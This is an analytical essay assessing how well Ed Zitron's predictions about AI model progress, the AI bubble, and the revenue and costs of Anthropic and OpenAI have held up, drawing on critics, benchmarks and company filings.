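In late 2025 Jon Bateman interviewed Zitron for a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In the episode, *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), they discussed two kinds of AI criticism. Technical critics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think LLMs won't lead to human-level AI. Financial critics, with Zitron among the most prominent, think AI companies can't earn back what they spend. Bateman asked whether someone who thinks there is a bubble must also think the technology is bad.

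The technical and financial criticisms of AI can each be right without the other. LLMs could stop well short of human intelligence and still be a good business if programmers and other customers paid more for them than they cost to provide. They could also keep improving while investors lose their money, for instance if competition pushes prices down. Kelsey Piper, who wrote The Argument's critique of Zitron, compares this to the dot-com boom, when the online shop Pets.com failed even though the internet went on to become bigger than people had imagined. The technical criticism becomes a financial one only when investors are paying for a breakthrough that hasn't happened. If Gary Marcus is right that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, anyone who bought shares in the hope that they would has overpaid, even if today's chatbots make money.

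Zitron told Bateman that LLMs were not a bad idea in themselves and that the finances overrode any hope for the technology. But he also said that the models weren't getting better and that the current ones were "pretty much what they're always gonna be like". The models have improved a great deal since. His financial argument didn't need this claim, and the claim gives people a reason to dismiss him without looking at the finances. Luu comes close to doing so, writing that even if Zitron is right about some company collapsing, this is "pretty uninteresting" compared with what the models can do.

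### Who recommends him

The Carnegie Endowment calls his articles on AI finances "must-reads, even for his critics". One reason is that he uncovers new information. Shortly before the interview, he had published figures for what OpenAI was spending to run its models, based on documents he had seen. Luu explains his popularity less flatteringly, saying that people who are angry about AI like to cite someone who shares their anger and has looked at the numbers, whether or not the numbers support him.

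Piper is a more reluctant ally. In 2024 Piper also thought it plausible that AI was a bubble, and is still glad that somebody is making the case, but wishes it were "being made better". The Argument would like a sceptic to examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic are each counting on the other to run out of money first, since their race to release new models could bankrupt the loser or both.

Heer doesn't think Zitron is a sceptic at all. He says a sceptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers. He considers Zitron's thinking closer to a conspiracy theory, whose author starts from real facts but fits them to a story he has already chosen. This is a reasonable description of Zitron's suspicions about OpenAI's revenue. It is less fair to his complaint that Microsoft stopped reporting its AI revenue in early 2025, which is a sensible worry for an investor.

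Heer took Zitron's Raghavan essay seriously when it came out, but by September 2026 he was complaining, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, that news outlets kept turning to Zitron when "far more qualified, sober, and accurate" critics were available. He cited a Vanity Fair interview in which Zitron said that LLMs were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry without the "insane financialization". OpenAI's reported revenue alone had been running at $24 billion a year in March. According to Heer, the magazine asked only one question about Zitron's failed predictions, which Zitron brushed off by saying he had learned a lot in two years.

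Airtime is limited, so Zitron must sometimes take a place that another critic could have had. But Heer doesn't show that editors would otherwise have called someone more careful. Luu recommends the arguments of a critic who writes as whitequark, but notes that they attract a much smaller audience than Zitron's. Luu also guesses that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI much more calmly, has more readers than Zitron among programmers, though not among the general public. Heer points out that financial experts and other journalists have also raised concerns about AI spending and company valuations. People who have heard those concerns only from Zitron may reject them along with his claims about the technology.

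## How well have his predictions and figures held up?

Most of Zitron's forecasts about what AI models would be able to do have failed, as have several about which companies would struggle. His record on company finances is more mixed. He badly underestimated how much Anthropic was earning, but the accounts that proved him wrong also showed costs and commitments at least as large as he had warned.

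### The forecasts that have come due

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu dropped predictions that were untestable or almost bound to come true, and corrected ChatGPT's misreadings, most of which would have made Zitron look wrong. Luu scored the remaining predictions alone and is almost certain that the review contains errors. A reader has already found that Luu mistook a forecast about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5. Because ChatGPT's list isn't a random sample, the review can't show what share of all Zitron's forecasts came true.

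In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier. In 2025, revenue also grew by 17% at Microsoft and 15% at Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Luu, Zitron had relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's traffic that contradicted most other estimates. His own theory should have made him more careful. The Rot Economy is about companies that raise revenue while their products get worse, so even a real decline in Facebook wouldn't have meant that Meta was dying.

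He also called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025 "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and suggested firing the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million users. By May 2026 it had more than 900 million monthly users, according to Mentat's *Gemini's 900 million*. Google can win users for a chatbot just by putting it in front of people, so these totals don't show how much anyone values it. But this is a weak defence of Zitron's prediction, because he had himself accused Google of pushing AI everywhere and so had good reason to expect a large number.

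Zitron wrote that Cursor, an AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer, implying that it would not fetch even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion.

Luu objects to Zitron's certainty as much as to his mistakes. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, so lower is better. Saying 50% scores 0.25 either way, but saying 99% and being wrong scores 0.98, so a few misses at that level of confidence would ruin almost anyone's score. Zitron doesn't give percentages, but he sounded similarly certain when he described one OpenAI forecast as "so egregious that I am surprised it's not some kind of financial crime". Luu says OpenAI has met that forecast so far.

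A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu still didn't count this as a success, because any company whose costs exceed its revenue must do one or the other.

That judgment is a little harsh, because Zitron also said OpenAI would need more money than any start-up had ever raised, which could easily have been wrong. OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). He was right about the scale of funding OpenAI needed, but too doubtful that investors would provide it. His 2024 forecast that subsidized prices would have to rise has also held up fairly well, given the move to token-based billing.

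### Whether the models got better

Zitron wrote in 2024 that he saw no sign that the transformer, the design behind LLMs, could do much more than it already did. The Hacker News user simianwords, who collects Zitron's predictions, reprints the passage. In December 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026, he said the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

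He reasoned that hallucinations had fallen as far as they were going to, and that this would hold everything else back. Luu had noticed in 2024 that a programmer could get fairly good code from a model by running it in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. The model still made mistakes, but other software caught many of them. Zitron was right that an LLM can't check its own answers against the world, but he didn't account for developers connecting it to tools that can. This works best in programming, where AI companies have also found many of their paying customers.

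Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, including during the periods in which Zitron saw no progress. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best.

He might reply that tests aren't work. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence on this point, because it gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The model still falls short on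 most projects, but it is clearly not "basically the same" as the agents of a year before.

The models have also become much cheaper for a given level of ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Even if AI companies are selling below cost, as Zitron could argue, and the later price covered only a tenth of the true cost, that cost would still have fallen 75-fold.

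Cheaper answers don't guarantee a smaller bill, however, so that part of Zitron's argument about costs survives.

Tests of what models do when they don't know a fact also give him some support. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Anyone who relies on it for facts still has to check them, as he has said all along. But in the firm's October results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of such questions. If one developer can get the rate that low, hallucination isn't the fixed limit he thought it was.

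Zitron's best evidence on AI's usefulness comes from the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Companies can take years to reorganize around a new tool, so this doesn't show that the models can't do the work. But four years after ChatGPT appeared, Zitron can still reasonably ask where the gains are.

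### Leaks, sums and Anthropic's accounts

In autumn 2025 Zitron published figures from leaked documents on what OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for computing. He reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud service from January to September. He says his reporting shows that OpenAI earned billions less and spent billions more in 2025 than people had believed.

People who dislike his conclusions have often taken this reporting seriously. The Carnegie Endowment praised his work on AI finances soon afterwards. In a Hacker News argument over whether he "does well with sources and data", the user simianwords criticised his arithmetic and his understanding of annualised revenue but did not dispute his documents.

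The Anthropic figure also looks plausible beside the company's own accounts. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) relays Reuters' finding, from a draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. At the pace Zitron reported, Amazon would have received about $3.5 billion of that over the full year. That is a little under half, a believable share given that Anthropic also rents from Google. Anthropic's accounts can't confirm or refute his figures for OpenAI.

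He did much worse when he tried to work out Anthropic's revenue himself. In March 2026, during the company's court case with the US Defense Department, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, stated that its revenue exceeded "$5 billion to date". News outlets had reported $4.5 billion for 2025 alone, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had supposedly just risen from $14 billion to $19 billion. Zitron thought these numbers couldn't all be true. In *The Beginning Of History*, he converted each published annualised figure to a month's revenue, filled some gaps with estimates, and got $3.64 billion for 2025. "There isn't a chance in Hell," he wrote, that Anthropic had made $4.5 billion. *Where's Ed*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, endorsed his calculations.

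Timothy B. Lee, a technology reporter who runs the newsletter Understanding AI, looked at the spreadsheet and found that Zitron had left out the first ten days of February and counted the first ten days of March twice. Zitron had also treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one, and skipped the rest of October. Someone else noticed that the spreadsheet contained a February 30.

The February and March errors nearly cancel out, but the autumn errors leave his total too low. Judging by the annualised figures Zitron was using, Anthropic was by then taking in between $417 million and $583 million a month. Adding back the missing month and the end of October brings his total to between $4.3 billion and $4.4 billion, close to the number he had called impossible. According to the draft prospectus, the real figure was nearly $4.6 billion.

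The period covered by Rao's $5 billion figure explains the statement. A Reuters report, quoted in a forum thread started by latinodev, said the figure ran from 2023 to the end of 2025 and left out 2026. The prospectus fits this. If revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, it was about $380 million in 2024, so those two years total roughly $5 billion before adding 2023. Zitron had considered that the figure might leave out recent months, but said the numbers still didn't line up.

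The question was fair, since "to date" in a March court filing would normally include January and February. Annualised revenue also has no official accounting definition, so companies can calculate it in ways that make them look better. According to Karen Kwok, a Reuters Breakingviews columnist quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use and multiplies them by 13, then adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. The arithmetic is reasonable, because 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days, but the figure can still mislead anyone who assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest rate.

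In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second, along with its first operating profit. Zitron responded with *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, which mocked the newspaper's certainty about a quarter that was only half over. Five months later, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. It showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026). The Journal's two figures add up to $15.7 billion, so Anthropic's revenue exceeded the forecast.

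| | Zitron | Anthropic's filings |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to July 2025 | about $1.5 billion | about $1.5 billion, with July estimated |
| Revenue, 2025 | $3.64 billion | nearly $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | doubted reports implying $15.7 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Long-term computing commitments | about $375 billion | at least $518 billion |

The top row comes from a 2025 post that daily.dev's *How Much Money Do OpenAI And Anthropic Actually Make?* summarizes. Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* reports that the S-1 gives $1.16 billion for the first half of that year. July probably added $333 million to $417 million. So Zitron could estimate revenue well from the same kind of published figures. By 2026 he seems to have been so sure the company was misleading people that he didn't check a total that supported his view.

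In the bottom row, he erred in the other direction, underestimating how much computing Anthropic had promised to pay for. The filings support him on cost in other ways. In 2025 the company spent more on computing and infrastructure than it took in from customers, and its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion. In the first half of 2026 it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, including a $72.4 billion accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that can convert into shares. Without that charge, the loss was $8.3 billion.

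These losses have grown more slowly than revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was nearly $8 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and about $1.75 in 2025. If every new customer cost more to serve than they paid, the losses should not have shrunk so quickly relative to revenue. The improvement is what we would expect from a company with high fixed costs and profitable customers, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic will make money.

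### Early or wrong

Zitron's defenders often say that he is early rather than wrong. They argue that nobody can time the end of a bubble, and that a critic who warned about technology shares in 1998 looked foolish for two years.

A friend of Luu's finds this defence incredible when people apply it to the models, because it implies that everyone will eventually realize the models of 2026 were no better than those of 2024. Changes in share prices could not make that true, because even if OpenAI went bankrupt, its models could still do things that Zitron said they would never do.

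The defence makes more sense for his claim about a bubble. Zitron had once put a date on its end, then wrote, in a passage Luu quotes, that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by the prediction. In *AI Bubble 2027*, published in August 2025, he instead described what the end would look like. Nvidia's growth would slow, funding would start to dry up, and OpenAI or Anthropic would collapse. One of the big technology companies would clearly stop spending on data centres, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, would fail. He said this could happen over the next 18 months, so he has until about February 2027.

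With two months left, some of his most important conditions look further from being met than when he wrote them. Funding has not dried up. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Neither it nor OpenAI has collapsed, and Furman expects the data centre boom to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. Zitron also thought it would be "nigh-on impossible" for either company to go public, but Nolan reported in October that Anthropic's listing could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

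Zitron can point to one partial success. He had warned that OpenAI's data centre project in Abilene, Texas, might fail. He says that in early 2026 OpenAI dropped out of a planned expansion there, but Oracle, its partner on the site, disputes this.

A later crash wouldn't necessarily make him right about value, either. Someone who calls a company overpriced is right only if its price eventually falls below its level at the time of the warning, and the longer the industry grows, the larger that fall has to be. Cursor would have to lose more than five-sixths of its sale price to be worth less than $10 billion.

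A crash could still happen. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called one "highly likely", although its writer hated to agree with Zitron. In March, *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*, in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, argued the opposite because revenue was growing faster than even the companies had expected. In autumn 2025 Anthropic had expected revenue of a little over $15 billion for all of 2026, but it made more than that in six months. In *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok accepts that the growth is real but thinks assuming it will last is dangerous, since some companies are already tiring of AI. Zitron agrees that customers are tiring of it, and in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* he put the whole industry's 2026 revenue at barely $100 billion.

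Anthropic's contracts show what it would take for Zitron to be right. Its $518 billion of planned spending averages about $52 billion a year over a decade. In the second quarter of 2026 it was taking in about $46 billion a year, so it has to keep growing just to pay for its computers. Dina reports that about 80% of the spending either can't be canceled or is owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and can leave at any time.
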